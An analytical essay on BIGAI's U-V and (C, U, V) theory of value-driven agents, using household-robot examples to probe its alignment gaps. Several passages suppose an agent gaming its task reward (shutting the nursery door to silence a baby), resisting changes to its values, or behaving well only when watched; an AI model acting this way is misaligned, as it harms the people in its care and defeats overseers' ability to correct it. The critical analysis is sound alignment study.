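# Value-driven agents and the U-V dual system in BIGAI's theory of general AI

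## BIGAI's theory and what U and V stand for

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is a state-backed research institute founded in 2020. It aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle an open-ended range of situations, as people do, rather than a fixed list of tasks. BIGAI's researchers hold that such a machine needs two separate systems, one of its own values (V), which make it set itself tasks, and one of skills and knowledge (U). A later version of the theory adds a cognitive architecture (C), which chooses which values to pursue and which skills to use. This version represents an agent as a point in (C, U, V) space and its development as a path through that space.

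BIGAI's researchers want to build machines with drives of their own, though much of the literature on AI safety advises against this. They seek to align these machines by giving them the same basic dimensions of value that people have. Whether this approach is sound depends on the details of the theory. In those details, neither U nor V means what a reader of decision theory or machine learning would expect.

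Song-Chun Zhu, who leads BIGAI, came to general AI from computer vision. He grew up in rural China, studied computer science at the University of Science and Technology of China, and earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 under David Mumford, a Fields medallist who had left pure mathematics for artificial intelligence. From 2002 he taught statistics and computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2003 he shared the Marr Prize, at the time the top award in computer vision, for work on image parsing, which breaks a picture into a structured description of its parts. This approach carries over into BIGAI's theory, where an agent understands a room by building a "parse graph" of the objects and people in it and the relations between them.

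### The parrot and the crow

The idea of a self-driven machine is older than BIGAI. In *AI*, the English adaptation of an essay he wrote in 2017, Zhu explains it by comparing a parrot with a crow. The parrot repeats phrases it hears often. Zhu likens it to the data-driven chatbots of the time, which produced speech without connecting it to objects, people or causes. The crow lives in a Japanese city, where researchers have watched carrion crows use cars as nutcrackers since the 1990s. It has a nut it cannot open, even by dropping it from a height. It lays the nut on a road and a car crushes the shell, but the kernel is now in the middle of the traffic. So the crow watches a junction, connects the lights with the cars stopping, moves to a wire above a pedestrian crossing, drops a nut there, and walks out to eat once the cars have stopped.

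Zhu draws several lessons from the bird. It carries out every step from seeing to acting without help, and it learns from few examples without a teacher. Its brain uses only 0.1 to 0.2 watts, compared with 10 to 25 for a human brain. Zhu calls the resulting research programme "small data for big tasks", in contrast to the "big data for small tasks" of deep learning.

The crow story is weak evidence. The researchers observed the crow's behaviour, and Zhu reconstructed the chain of reasoning behind it. His account includes repeated failed drops and some trial and error in the traffic, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the crow does not run through the problem several times. He also raises, but doesn't fully settle, the objection that evolution had already trained the crow, which would mean that big data was involved. The chatbots of the late 2010s are also a poor proxy for later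 language models.

The point about where tasks come from still holds despite these objections. The crow goes after the nut because it is hungry, without anyone assigning it the task.

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which proposes BIGAI's test of general intelligence, applies the point to household robots. A robot that serves a family may meet a crying baby it hasn't been trained to handle, a hundred-dollar bill on the floor that looks like litter, or a small child who asks for sharp scissors to play with. Designers can add training data and rules, but these are finite, and the robot will eventually meet a case they don't cover. It therefore has to generate tasks for itself, and Peng and colleagues propose that values drive it to do so. In their view, the GPT models of the time fell short partly because they had no such source of tasks.

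If nobody can list a robot's tasks in advance, the robot needs some way of working out what to do next, but it doesn't necessarily need preferences of its own. It could instead try to infer what the people in the house would want and care about nothing else. Peng and colleagues are careful on this point, calling a built-in value system "one feasible approach". A robot built for plain obedience would fail in the scissors case, because it would hand over the scissors when the right response is to refuse.

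### Clearing the table: the basic terms

Suppose a robot has the job of clearing a family's dinner table, and three plates stand on it.

A *reward* is a number that tells the robot how well it is doing, say one point for each plate that reaches the dishwasher. He, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework*, use the word in this ordinary sense, for feedback on a single task; their example is chopping vegetables into even pieces. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each situation: with the table in this state, reach for that plate. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that searches for the policy with the highest expected reward over time. He and colleagues give the standard formula, which, written out term by term, is

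π* = argmax over π of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is a policy, π* is the best policy, and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

The *value function* of reinforcement learning, usually written V^π(s), gives the reward that the robot can expect from situation s onward if it follows policy π. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the policy puts away one plate per step, three plates on the table are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A policy that waits one step before starting gets only 0.9 × 2.71, or about 2.44, from the same table. Value in this sense is only a forecast of reward under a policy, so if the designers change what earns points, every value changes.

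A *utility function* ranks outcomes. On the classic definition, which Zhu adopts in *AI*, U(a) is greater than U(b) whenever the agent prefers a to b. The family prefers a clear table to a full one, but prefers a full table to a clear table and a broken plate. When outcomes are certain, any numbers that keep this order will work. When the agent maximises expected utility over uncertain outcomes, the gaps between the numbers also matter.

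If the robot throws the plates into the dishwasher at top speed and chips two of them, it still earns its three points, but the family is unhappy. This is a failure of *alignment*, the match between what a system pursues and what people want from it. There are two broad ways to improve alignment. *Value specification* means stating the wish precisely enough for a machine to act on, such as by subtracting five points for a chipped plate, then adding penalties for a scratched table and a frightened cat. *Value learning* means having the robot infer what the family wants from what its members do, choose or correct. Peng and colleagues expect both to be used for BIGAI's agents. Designers would write some value functions from prior knowledge, such as a high value on human safety, and then adjust them with feedback from people.

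### Two meanings of "value"

Peng and colleagues distinguish their use of "value" from its meaning in reinforcement learning to avoid confusion. In reinforcement learning, they write, a value is the expected reward of a state under a policy, and it guides the agent towards a goal. Their own values do not depend on tasks or need a goal, and they range over what the paper calls fluent space. A fluent is any quantity that can change over time, such as the temperature of the water in a pot, how tired someone is or how close two friends are. Zhu credits the word to Newton. The space may cover something as small as a game or as large as a society or an agent's whole life. An agent can prefer blue to red, tidiness to mess or cooperation to competition, and these preferences need not change with what it is doing.

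Once the robot has put the last plate from the dinner table in the dishwasher, it can earn no more points, so its forecast of future points drops to zero. A preference for tidiness would remain, and might lead the robot to pick up the coat lying in the hall, even though nobody mentioned it.

That difference is real but smaller than the two vocabularies suggest. Peng and colleagues grant that both kinds of value drive an agent's actions and that the agent tries to maximise them. Reinforcement learning can also express a standing preference over states of the world, as a reward that never switches off. Some of the support they offer for self-driven agents is of this sort, such as curiosity-driven programs that learn useful skills as they explore. BIGAI's V is therefore better compared to the reward or utility function than to V^π, which is calculated from the reward.

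He and colleagues put task reward and value in different parts of their scheme. Reinforcement learning belongs to C, as one way of getting a task done once the agent has chosen which values to raise. The agent maximises the task reward as a means of increasing V.

The phrase "values of its own" is also ambiguous. It means that the values belong to the agent rather than to any one task, much as hunger belongs to the crow. The agent does not make them up. Peng and colleagues speak of endowing the machine with a value system, so someone has to supply those values. Calling them "intrinsic" does not settle whether they are good.

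### How U changed sides

U began on the side of values. In *AI* Zhu argues that a robot living among people must grasp what they value, and he writes those values as a utility function *u*, made up of what an action gains and what it costs. He defines it on fluents and then borrows an idea from physics. Let **f** be the list of all the fluents in a situation. The gradient of U with respect to **f** gives an arrow at every point of the space, and the arrow shows the direction of steepest gain. Arrows that come from a single function U can never lead uphill all the way round a circle. Whoever walks a closed loop ends at the same U as at the start, so the gains and losses on the way must cancel:

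∮ ∇U · d**f** = 0

Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A breaks this rule. They would gain at each step by moving from C to B, from B to A, and from A to C, yet end up where they started. No function U can describe such preferences, which Zhu calls a whirlpool. Where there are no whirlpools, the field of arrows is what physicists call "conservative" and U is its potential function. In Zhu's picture, people move toward higher values of U.

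A small experiment shows what he had in mind. Zhu put several kinds of chair and stool in his office and his laboratory and recorded where his students chose to sit. Two of his doctoral students then simulated a human body in various sitting postures and calculated the pressure on six parts of it, the back, buttocks and head among them. From this they derived a curve for each part that relates pressure to discomfort. The values in this case belong to the people on the chairs, and the machine's job is to recover them, which is value learning in the sense above. (The notation in *AI* is not tidy. The letter *u* also serves for the loss function of a face-recognition program, the score that its training tries to improve, and in a diagram of two minds teaching each other the value function is the Greek letter μ.)

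*Dark, Beyond Deep*, a 2020 paper by Yixin Zhu and colleagues, kept U as utility and made it one of five domains of common sense, along with functionality, physics, intent and causality. These domains are called "dark", by analogy with dark matter, because a picture does not show them and a viewer has to supply them to understand it. Zhu gives nearly the same list in *AI*. He describes utility as an invisible force behind human behaviour.

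Peng and colleagues later gave U a different meaning. Their U-system is the agent's understanding of external physical and social rules, and their V-system is the set of value functions behind its self-driven behaviour. They call the two together the "U-V dual system" and also describe them as ability and value, but they do not say what U abbreviates. The split has a plausible source in *AI*, where Zhu says that two forces shape any intelligent animal: the physical world, with its chains of cause and effect, and the inner values that survival has formed. U and V match these forces rather well, but the definition of U fits the paper's own scoring less well, because U there covers ability in general, from language to motor skills, and motor skills do not amount to an understanding of rules.

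He and colleagues come down on the side of skill. They define U as a set of "potential functions",

U = {u₁, u₂, …, u_N}

each of which takes in a scene and returns some output, such as the names of the objects in it. Each skill has parameters that learning adjusts, and a skill counts as "activated" only when its accuracy passes a threshold. The 2023 meaning survives inside this one. Faced with a kitchen, an agent with poor skills finds a stove and a pot, while a better one also grasps that the stove heats the pot. V is the set of value functions, and it takes in the agent's urges, preferences and social affections as well as benefits to itself or its group. He and colleagues suggest thinking of V as a long list of numbers, one for each human need, with health, wealth and peace as examples.

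The phrase "potential function" has thus changed meaning along with the letter. In *AI* it meant a person's values drawn as a landscape, but in the 2026 paper it can be a neural network that recognises objects. He and colleagues also write that an agent activates only a few of a very large number of "potential skills", where "potential" seems to mean little more than "possible".

"Utility-value system" is the wrong name for the theory as it has stood since 2023. The name would also be redundant, because utility in the traditional sense is a way of representing values. BIGAI's U is not the utility function of decision theory, and its V is not the forecast V^π, as a reader from AI safety might assume.

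Separating U from V helps locate the cause of a failure. A robot that breaks a plate because it misjudged the weight has a fault in U. If it breaks the plate because it places no value on plates, the fault is in V, or in the part of C that ranks one value above another. Improving the robot's skills fixes the first kind of fault but may make the second worse.

Zhu has also linked his ideas to Wang Yangming (1472–1529), the Ming-dynasty philosopher who held that moral principle lies in the mind, not in things outside it. Wang's view resembles a theory that starts from inner values, but the case for V does not depend on the resemblance. Peng and colleagues base their levels of value on Western psychology, mainly Maslow's hierarchy of needs. He and colleagues quote an old Chinese saying, that the superior man looks to righteousness and the inferior man to advantage, but only to illustrate that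 people's values differ.

A passage in *AI* on the ancient character for virtue comes closer to an ethics. Zhu reads the character as a crossroads, a heart and ten watching eyes. He concludes that society judges whether a choice is moral, and that a robot should predict how people will react and go ahead if they will approve. This rule gives the robot no reason to behave well when nobody will find out, or to hold back when onlookers wrongly approve.

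### Five questions for a theory of alignment

A description of an agent with values can be very detailed, with modules and equations, without explaining how to make those values good. A theory of alignment has to do more than this, and should answer five questions, each of which needs its own answer.

1. What are the target values? "Human values" is too vague to count as an answer. He and colleagues allow for one agent that puts wealth before health and another that does the reverse, and even in a single household the parents and the child disagree about the scissors.

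2. How do the values get into the machine? Somebody may write them down, or the machine may learn them from people, and each route fails in its own way. Written rules leave things out. Behaviour is an unreliable guide to wishes, since people do plenty of things they would rather not do.

3. How can anyone check that the right values are in there? One robot clears the table because it prefers order and another because it has learned that someone is watching. They look the same for as long as someone watches.

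4. Do the values last as the agent grows? In many designs this is a worry about accidents. In BIGAI's it is part of the plan, because He and colleagues expect V to change and to gain new dimensions with experience. The theory then has to say which changes count as growing up and which as *value drift*, a movement away from the values that the designers intended.

5. How do people correct a mistake? Peng and colleagues call for separate systems, independent of the value-driven agent, to regulate the tasks it generates and constrain what it does. Such a system can block a bad action. Repairing the values behind the action is another job, and an agent that acts to raise its present values may have a reason to resist having them changed.

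## How the agent turns values into tasks and actions

Peng and colleagues use the example of a hungry monkey and some out-of-reach bananas to explain how a value leads to an action. Hunger gives the monkey the task of picking and eating the bananas. Gravity and friction then restrict what it can do. The monkey cannot jump two metres high, but it can climb the tree, so it climbs. Peng and colleagues call this sequence the "value-causality-behavior chain".

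In BIGAI's theory, causality means the natural and social laws that determine which routes lead to a goal. It sits between an agent's values and its behaviour, so it matters to anyone trying to infer the values from the behaviour. A monkey that sits still under the bananas may not be hungry, or it may be hungry but unable to climb, and its behaviour looks the same either way.

The other example is a messy table. The driving force is a wish for tidiness, which may belong to the person who tidies or to somebody else. If it is somebody else's, the chain lacks a step, because the person who tidies must already value other people's wishes.

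Both examples also involve only one value. A household agent would have many, so it would need a procedure for choosing among them, setting a goal and reaching it. The (C, U, V) framework includes such a procedure, set out by He and colleagues.

### One turn of the cycle

Their standard example is a hungry agent in a kitchen. (A machine needs no dinner, so "satiety" is best read as a number inside a simulated agent that goes up with a meal.) The agent learns online, which means that it learns while it acts. In the formulas below, x is the scene in front of the agent, and each θ is a set of adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. Put in order, the steps that He and colleagues describe make this loop:

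1. The agent chooses which values to pursue now, V_select(V; θ_agent). The value selector takes in the set of value functions V and the agent profile θ_agent, and returns the active dimensions of value. For the hungry agent these include satiety.
2. It chooses skills to suit those values, U_select(U, V_select, x; θ_Uselect). Hunger calls for visual recognition to find the food, language to read a recipe, and motion to open the refrigerator.
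3. It builds a parse graph of the present scene, PG_Gen(x, U_select; θ_PG). The graph contains the stove, the pot, the ingredients and the relations between them.
4. It generates one or more target parse graphs, PG_PlanGen(x, U_select, V_select; θ_PGplan). Each describes a future scene in which the agent expects the chosen values to be higher. The hungry agent might plan to cook from scratch or to heat a ready meal in the microwave.
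5. It looks for a path from the present graph to a target graph. This path is the task.
6. It acts, following the policy π* that maximises expected discounted task reward, and updates the graph as the scene changes. When it slices a carrot, the graph gains a node for each slice. If an ingredient turns out to be missing, it plans again.
7. It receives a task reward and feedback on its values. It uses them to improve its skills and to adjust the two selectors, then returns to step 1.

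The profile in step 1 gives the agent its character. For example, a very diligent agent would activate responsibility ahead of comfort and finish its work before sitting down. He and colleagues also use the profile to represent cultural differences, such as individualism versus collectivism, without changing the list of values.

In the formula for step 1, the value selector receives V and θ_agent but not the scene, so it would make the same choice in an empty house as in one with a crying baby. This is probably an oversight, since He and colleagues introduce the module with "Given a scene x" and expect it to take account of the agent's surroundings and energy level.

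Adding x to the formula would not fully fix the problem. The agent receives the scene as raw sights and sounds and needs skills to recognise anything in them. It picks those skills in step 2 to serve values it has already chosen. An agent that has chosen satiety will pick skills for finding food and build its parse graph with those skills alone. A baby on the floor might be missing from the graph, or might appear only as an obstacle on the way to the refrigerator. To notice that the baby is crying, the agent would need to run some skills all the time or use the last turn's parse graph when it next chooses values. The formulas include neither change, though either would be easy to make.

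### What counts as a task

A task in this theory is a change from one kind of scene to another. Peng and colleagues define it as a pair,

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

where φ_initial covers the states in which the task can start and φ_target the states in which it counts as done. No kitchen is ever in exactly the same state twice, so each φ is a whole set of states that agree on a list of features:

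φ = { s | f_i(s) = t_i, for i = 1, 2, …, k }

Here s is a state of the environment, f_i measures one feature, such as the distance between two objects, and t_i is the result the feature must have. Some features are social, such as where someone believes an object is, so a task may require the agent to change a person's belief as well as move a plate.

*Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a similar pair, an initial and a final state, built from graphs of things, their relations and their attributes. The aim is to remove an ambiguity in ordinary language. For example, "object recognition" can refer to two different tasks, giving probabilities over a fixed list of categories or making up a label in words.

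A set of this kind leaves out anything that is not on its list of features. If the features describe only the table, the table counts as clear whether the plates are in the dishwasher or in the bin. He and colleagues define the task as the path between the two parse graphs, so the route is part of the task, and this definition could in principle rule out the bin. Whether it does depends on how the agent ranks paths. They want the agent to choose the plan that is most likely to succeed while using the fewest resources, and throwing the plates in the bin scores rather well on that measure.

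### The hungry agent and the crying baby

Suppose that the household agent is hungry and on its way to the kitchen when it sees a crying baby, and suppose that it has some way of noticing. Cooking would raise its satiety by 0.6. Picking up the baby would raise another of its values, care, by 0.7. To choose between them the agent needs an exchange rate between satiety and care, and the simplest one is a weighted sum, with the weights taken from the agent profile:

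score = (weight of satiety × gain in satiety) + (weight of care × gain in care)

| Agent profile | Cooking | Picking up the baby | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiety 0.7, care 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | Cook |
| Satiety 0.4, care 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Pick up the baby |

The choice changes when the weight of satiety passes about 0.54. The two agents have the same values and skills and see the same scene, so they differ only in their profiles. An agent can therefore share all of people's basic value dimensions and still leave the baby on the floor.

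The weighted sum is only an illustration, because He and colleagues do not specify how an agent trades one value against another. They give the example of choosing between a quick, unhealthy snack and a nutritious meal that takes longer, and say that such conflicts require "sophisticated mechanisms for evaluating trade-offs".

A different rule can change the result. He and colleagues define the value selector's output as showing only whether each dimension is active, although they later write that the selector increases the "weight" of a dimension. If the output is only on or off, and the selector activates satiety alone, the baby does not affect the agent's choice. If it activates both values and they count equally, the agent picks up the baby, by 0.7 to 0.6. The selector would then largely determine the choice before the agent compared any gains.

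He and colleagues arrange values in levels, from an agent's own needs up to those of the group. They present the levels as the way people develop and don't propose them as a rule for each decision. An agent could still use them as a strict ranking, satisfying each level before moving to the next, but a hungry agent would then eat before tending to the crying baby.

Skill also affects the choice. If the agent with the higher weight on care thinks it has only an even chance of calming the baby, its expected gain in care falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and the score for picking up the baby falls to 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21. Cooking still scores 0.24, so the agent cooks. This change comes from U, although an observer might attribute it to V.

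The agent could also do both tasks, one after the other. If the agent that puts satiety first multiplies the score of its second task by a discount factor of 0.9, cooking first gives 0.42 + 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.609, and going to the baby first gives 0.21 + 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.588. The agent would therefore cook while the baby cried, for an advantage of 0.021. Apart from the discount, this calculation assumes that comforting the baby is worth as much after cooking as before. A better model would let the situation get worse while the agent waited, but someone would have to specify how much worse.

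### When task reward and value come apart

The example gives the figures 0.6 and 0.7, but a real agent would have to learn them. He and colleagues define the effect of a scene on the chosen values as "an unknown underlying function" of its parse graph. The agent acts, sees what happens to its values, and gradually learns which scenes raise them. The researchers compare this process to a chef adjusting the ingredients and timing after each dish.

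An agent can learn from a hundred dinners which ones leave it satisfied, because mistakes in cooking are frequent and do little harm. It should not learn by trial how bad it is to leave a toddler next to a pan of hot oil. Somebody has to specify such values beforehand, as Peng and colleagues would for human safety. The (C, U, V) formulas allow for a value function set in advance, but they don't distinguish the parts of V that the agent may learn by trial from the parts it must have from the start.

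The task reward also has a gap, because the policy maximises r(state, action) but none of the modules produces r. He and colleagues start with the rewards already defined, and any learning algorithm can then learn the policy. An obvious way to define r is to give the agent a point when it reaches the target parse graph.

Suppose that in the target graph the baby is quiet, and that the agent checks this by listening. It can shut the nursery door, which makes the house quiet at once and earns the full point. It can also pick up the baby and walk around with it, which brings quiet four steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the point is then worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Shutting the door is therefore the best policy under the formula for π*, even though it does not raise care, which is the value the agent chose the task to raise.

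He and colleagues partly address this problem by giving their agent feedback on its values as well as on the task. If the agent shuts the door and its care value does not rise, it has evidence that the task reward was a poor stand-in for care. An agent that learns from a single reward has no other feedback to compare that reward with. This advantage is probably the best argument for keeping values and task rewards separate.

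How much it helps depends on where the value feedback comes from. If the agent calculates care from its own parse graph, the error can spread. An agent that hears nothing from behind the door may record a calm baby, and its care value will go up along with its reward. If the parents supply the feedback, they can report that the baby was still crying, but then the agent's values depend on people noticing. He and colleagues call value feedback subjective and accept that the same action may be evaluated differently depending on the agent's priorities or on who is judging.

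The description of the policy also blurs the distinction between task reward and value. The formula for the policy contains only the task reward, but in the next sentence the agent updates its policy to maximise "the cumulative value feedback". These are equivalent only if the task reward tracks value exactly, and nothing in the formulas ensures that it does.

The way the selectors learn makes this more serious. He and colleagues suggest that an agent which keeps getting higher rewards for prioritising health may come to give health more weight. Rewards that were supposed to serve the agent's values would then help to set them. Cooking succeeds nearly every time, but calming a baby is harder, and an agent that often fails at it will get little reward for care. Once the weight on satiety has risen from 0.4 to 0.55, the agent in the table chooses to cook. He and colleagues want the selectors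 to be stable enough to ignore noise, but repeated failure at a difficult task is not noise. A designer could prevent this by letting task rewards adjust the skills but not the value selector, though the agent would lose some of the adaptability the theory aims for.

### How much of the cycle has a training method

He and colleagues describe the modules mostly by their inputs and outputs, and suggest neural networks for some of them. They report no trained system that runs the whole cycle. (At the machine-learning conference ICLR, in his 2025 talk *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Zhu presented the virtual girl Tong Tong as an agent that gets its plans and actions from a value system of its own.)

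The generator of the present parse graph is the most concrete module. In He and colleagues' proposal, an object detector finds the things in an image and where they are, and a second network, of a kind designed to work on graphs, fills in the relations. Training means solving

min over θ_PG of (1/|D|) Σ loss( PG, PG_Gen(x, U_select; θ_PG) )

D is a collection of scenes, each with the skills an agent applied to it and the parse graph the agent produced. The loss measures how much the machine's graph differs from the agent's. If the agent's graph includes the relation that the stove heats the pot and the machine's graph includes only that the pot is on the stove, the missing relation adds to the loss. Training adjusts θ_PG to minimize the average loss over the whole collection.

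A useful side effect of this method is that the generator can't lower its loss by making the scene look better than it is, because the loss compares the graph with a label. If value feedback trained the generator directly, the generator could raise the agent's values by leaving the crying baby out of the graph.

There is no matching formula for the generator of target graphs or for either selector. Labelled scenes would not be enough to train them, because a label for the value selector would have to show which value an agent should put first, and people agree less about that than about where the pot is.

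### Cognitive and task completeness

He and his colleagues define two standards for how capable the cycle could become. One, *cognitive completeness*, concerns understanding. People see the same kitchen differently, and a framework is cognitively complete if, for every parse graph in the human "cognitive space", some setting of θ_PG generates it. They limit this to reasonable ways of seeing and acting, so the kitchen's parse graphs include washing vegetables, chopping them and cleaning up, but need not include dismantling the kitchen.

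This definition only requires that a suitable θ_PG exist. Training might never find it, and the setting that represents the cook's view of the kitchen may differ from the one that represents the child's. He and colleagues also give a much stricter version for a single agent, whose skills must let it form graphs that cover all the reasonable actions in a scene. A network design could satisfy the first version even if every agent built from it failed the second.

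Much depends on what counts as "reasonable" here, but He and colleagues give no test for it. Breaking a window becomes reasonable when the kitchen is on fire, and an agent that had never represented that action would be worse off. The restriction may even be a mistake for safety, since an agent that looks after a toddler also needs to foresee unreasonable actions.

An agent has *task completeness* if it can find every possible target parse graph that would raise its values, and a path to each from the present one. Speed does not matter. An agent that can only wash vegetables today is still task-complete if it will eventually learn to prepare a delicious meal, however many times it fails first.

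The definition depends on two things the framework leaves open. To find every graph that raises its values, the agent must know how graphs affect values, and that function is still unknown. The agent must also know whether a graph counts as raising its values when one value goes up and another goes down. For example, cooking while the baby cries might raise satiety by 0.6 and lower care by 0.2, and the definition does not specify whether that scene belongs on the list.

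Making an agent more complete does not make it safer. A baby might stop crying because a parent is holding it or because somebody has given it a sedative. If the agent's care value responds only to the crying, a task-complete agent will find both outcomes and a way to reach each. He and colleagues restrict cognitive completeness to what is reasonable, but they define task completeness over all possible targets. Task completeness measures the agent's power, and how desirable that power is depends on V.

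### Are other kinds of learning special cases?

He and colleagues claim that the main existing kinds of machine learning are "a subset" of the (C, U, V) framework. They place supervised learning, in which the system receives labelled examples, in U, as the training of a skill. They place active learning, in which the system chooses which examples to ask about, in U in one passage and in both U and V in another. They assign reinforcement learning to C, but when they use it as a simple case of the whole system, they describe it as having a value function fixed by the task reward, which gives it a V as well.

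The shifting labels don't refute the claim, because supervised, active and reinforcement learning can each be obtained by simplifying the cycle. In supervised learning, the agent has one skill, selects it every time, does no planning, and adjusts the skill's parameters on labelled examples. Active learning adds a value that rises when the agent finds an informative example. In reinforcement learning, V contains a single value equal to the task reward, and the parse graph records the whole state. This makes the selectors redundant and leaves only the search for π*.

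Supervised and reinforcement learning fit the framework easily because it allows any learning algorithm at the stage where the agent learns to act. Showing that supervised learning fits inside the cycle therefore reveals nothing new about it. A special case is more informative when a result about the general theory, such as a guarantee that the agent will learn, also applies to it.

Universal artificial intelligence, by contrast, is a mathematical theory that derives an essentially unique agent from one formal definition of intelligence. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents this as an advantage over frameworks "with some gaps to be filled in later". No real computer could run the ideal agent, but because its definition is complete, a critic can work out what it would do in a given environment and object to it. A critic of the (C, U, V) agent first has to choose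 a trade-off rule, a task reward and a way to train the selectors, and BIGAI's researchers could fairly reply that they would have chosen differently.

Reinforcement learning may also cover a (C, U, V) agent as a special case, provided the agent's values and weights never change. This would be a very large reinforcement learning problem in which the state consists of the scene and the agent's adjustable parameters, the actions include choosing values and skills, and the reward is the weighted gain in value. A changing V is the part of the framework that ordinary reinforcement learning does not cover, because the agent then no longer has one fixed reward to maximise.

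## Which values the agent is given, and by whom

The agent's cycle starts from a list of values, V, that someone has to write. Peng and colleagues want these values to match human ones, so they draw on three psychological theories of what people need or care about: Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, Clayton Alderfer's theory of existence, relatedness and growth (ERG), and Shalom Schwartz's research on values across cultures. The resulting scale has five levels, which run from physiological and survival needs, through emotional and social values, to the values of a group.

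### Three theories and one ladder

Maslow's 1943 list also has five steps: bodily needs, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation, by which he meant becoming everything one can be. A need mostly starts to motivate a person once the needs below it are reasonably well satisfied. In 1969 Alderfer reduced the list to three groups. Existence covers food, pay and physical safety, relatedness covers ties with other people, and growth covers the wish to develop one's abilities. He also dropped the strict order. In his ERG theory, a person can pursue all three at once, and someone who cannot satisfy the need for growth may go back to wanting more company or more money.

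Schwartz instead studied the principles that people say guide their lives. His theory has ten broad types of value, including security, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to one), universalism (care for everyone) and power. *From Human Mind to Artificial Intelligence* (Jin and Liu, 2025), a Chinese review of what psychology can offer AI alignment, describes the ten types as stable across cultures. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, without ranking them. Neighbouring values tend to be compatible and opposite ones tend to conflict. Power is roughly opposite universalism.

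A builder would like a theory of values to settle conflicts between values, but the three theories disagree about them. In the case of the hungry agent and the crying baby, Maslow's theory puts hunger first until it is mostly satisfied, Alderfer's allows both needs to be active at once, and Schwartz's makes the answer depend on whose priorities the agent has. Together, the theories therefore give much better support for a list of dimensions than for a ranking.

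BIGAI's ladder also differs from Maslow's at the top, where it puts the good of the group instead of a person's own fulfilment. Schwartz's theory includes group welfare but doesn't rank it above other values. The change may well be wise, since a robot that put its own fulfilment first could cause trouble. But in making it, BIGAI's researchers decided for themselves what a machine ought to value.

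He and colleagues later sorted the values into three tiers: V₀ for what serves the individual, V₊ for what arises between one person and another, and V₊₊ for what concerns the individual and the group. The tiers match almost one for one the three universal requirements to which Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky traced human values in a 1987 paper: people's biological needs, coordination between people, and the welfare and survival of the group. He and his colleagues don't cite Schwartz, but Peng and colleagues do cite the 1987 paper.

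| Tier | Values that He and colleagues name | Nearest group in ERG | Nearest requirement in Schwartz and Bilsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₀ | Health, safety, satiety, pleasure, comfort, cleanliness | Existence | Biological needs |
| V₊ | Recognition, privacy, belonging, reputation, etiquette, responsibility | Relatedness | Coordination between people |
| V₊₊ | Democracy, civilization, the rule of law | None | Welfare and survival of the group |

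Growth has no obvious place in the table. He and colleagues mention knowledge and personal growth as things a young person might care about, but do not assign them to a tier.

The values also differ in how directly an agent can act on them. Satiety is the state of one body, and a meal raises it within the hour, but nothing a household robot does in that time will raise democracy. A value like satiety can therefore generate tasks, as the theory requires, while the V₊₊ values would mostly rule out some ways of doing tasks generated by other values.

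"Group" is ambiguous as well. He and colleagues also call the group a "community of interest", and their examples of collective concepts are family, community and nation. All of these have outsiders. A robot can raise its family's welfare by taking the neighbours' parking space, and people have done much worse out of loyalty to a nation. Jin and Liu report research that traces the persistence of human altruism partly to people's preference for their own group. A builder who wants a robot to care about everyone therefore can't rely on copying human group feeling.

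Which values belong on the list is still an open research question, even among researchers close to BIGAI. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), Ye, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University's State Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence proposed a method for building a value system for language models.

### How the values get in

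He and colleagues argue that writing value functions in advance, such as the high value on human safety, gives an agent clear values and avoids a weakness of language models. A chatbot learns from text by huge numbers of people whose values conflict, so it may express values that are mistaken, contradictory or outside "mainstream societal norms".

Developers write principles for language models too, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. In constitutional AI, as Jin and Liu describe it, developers draw up principles such as honesty and respect for privacy, and the model judges its own candidate answers against them. Jin and Liu object that such principles can't cover every moral conflict and that they rest on the developers' judgement, which may be biased. Both objections also apply to a value function. When designers write values down, they themselves settle the disagreement found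 in the training text. Mainstream values may also be wrong. For example, a robot that follows the local norm will bring the broom to the daughter in a town where most families expect daughters to do the cleaning.

People can also teach an agent values through preference learning. A person compares two outcomes, such as a robot tidying away a child's half-built castle and a robot cleaning around it, and the program adjusts its scores until the preferred outcome scores higher. Peng and colleagues call values of this sort implicit, and they also allow for explicit values and mixtures of the two. Parents can read an explicit value function and object to it before the robot arrives, but an implicit one is spread over the program's parameters, so they will find out about it from what the robot does. Jin and Liu warn that an AI system may also learn the biases of the people who give the feedback,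 and even amplify them.

He and colleagues add demonstration by "experienced agents", modeled on how children extend their values by imitating their parents. The idea has decent support in psychology. Jin and Liu cite Albert Bandura's social learning theory, which holds that people pick up values by watching what others do and what comes of it. But a child starts with affections and fears that a robot lacks. Jin and Liu also list schools, friends and social institutions alongside the family, and these sources correct one another to some extent. A robot that learns from one household has only that household's habits to copy, including the bad ones. "Experienced agents" could also include robots. If older robots teach newer ones, a mistake in the first robot's values can pass to later robots without any person having demonstrated it.

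Each route lets different people decide the agent's values: engineers, whoever supplies the feedback, or the family at home. A robot that learned in all three ways would need an order of precedence among them, which the (C, U, V) formulas don't contain. For example, the engineers might insist that no amount of feedback from a reckless family may lower the value the robot places on human safety.

### One list for every culture

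All of BIGAI's agents share one list of values, so differences between cultures have to go into the agent profile. He and colleagues describe the profile as a "latent embedding", a set of numbers that needn't correspond to anything a person could name. They say it can hold both innate preferences and norms the agent has learned from its society.

Some cultural differences can be represented by giving the same values different weights. Suppose a widow could go on living alone or move in with her son. A robot from an individualist culture might give more weight to her independence, and one from a collectivist culture more weight to the family being together, though both robots can recognise both values.

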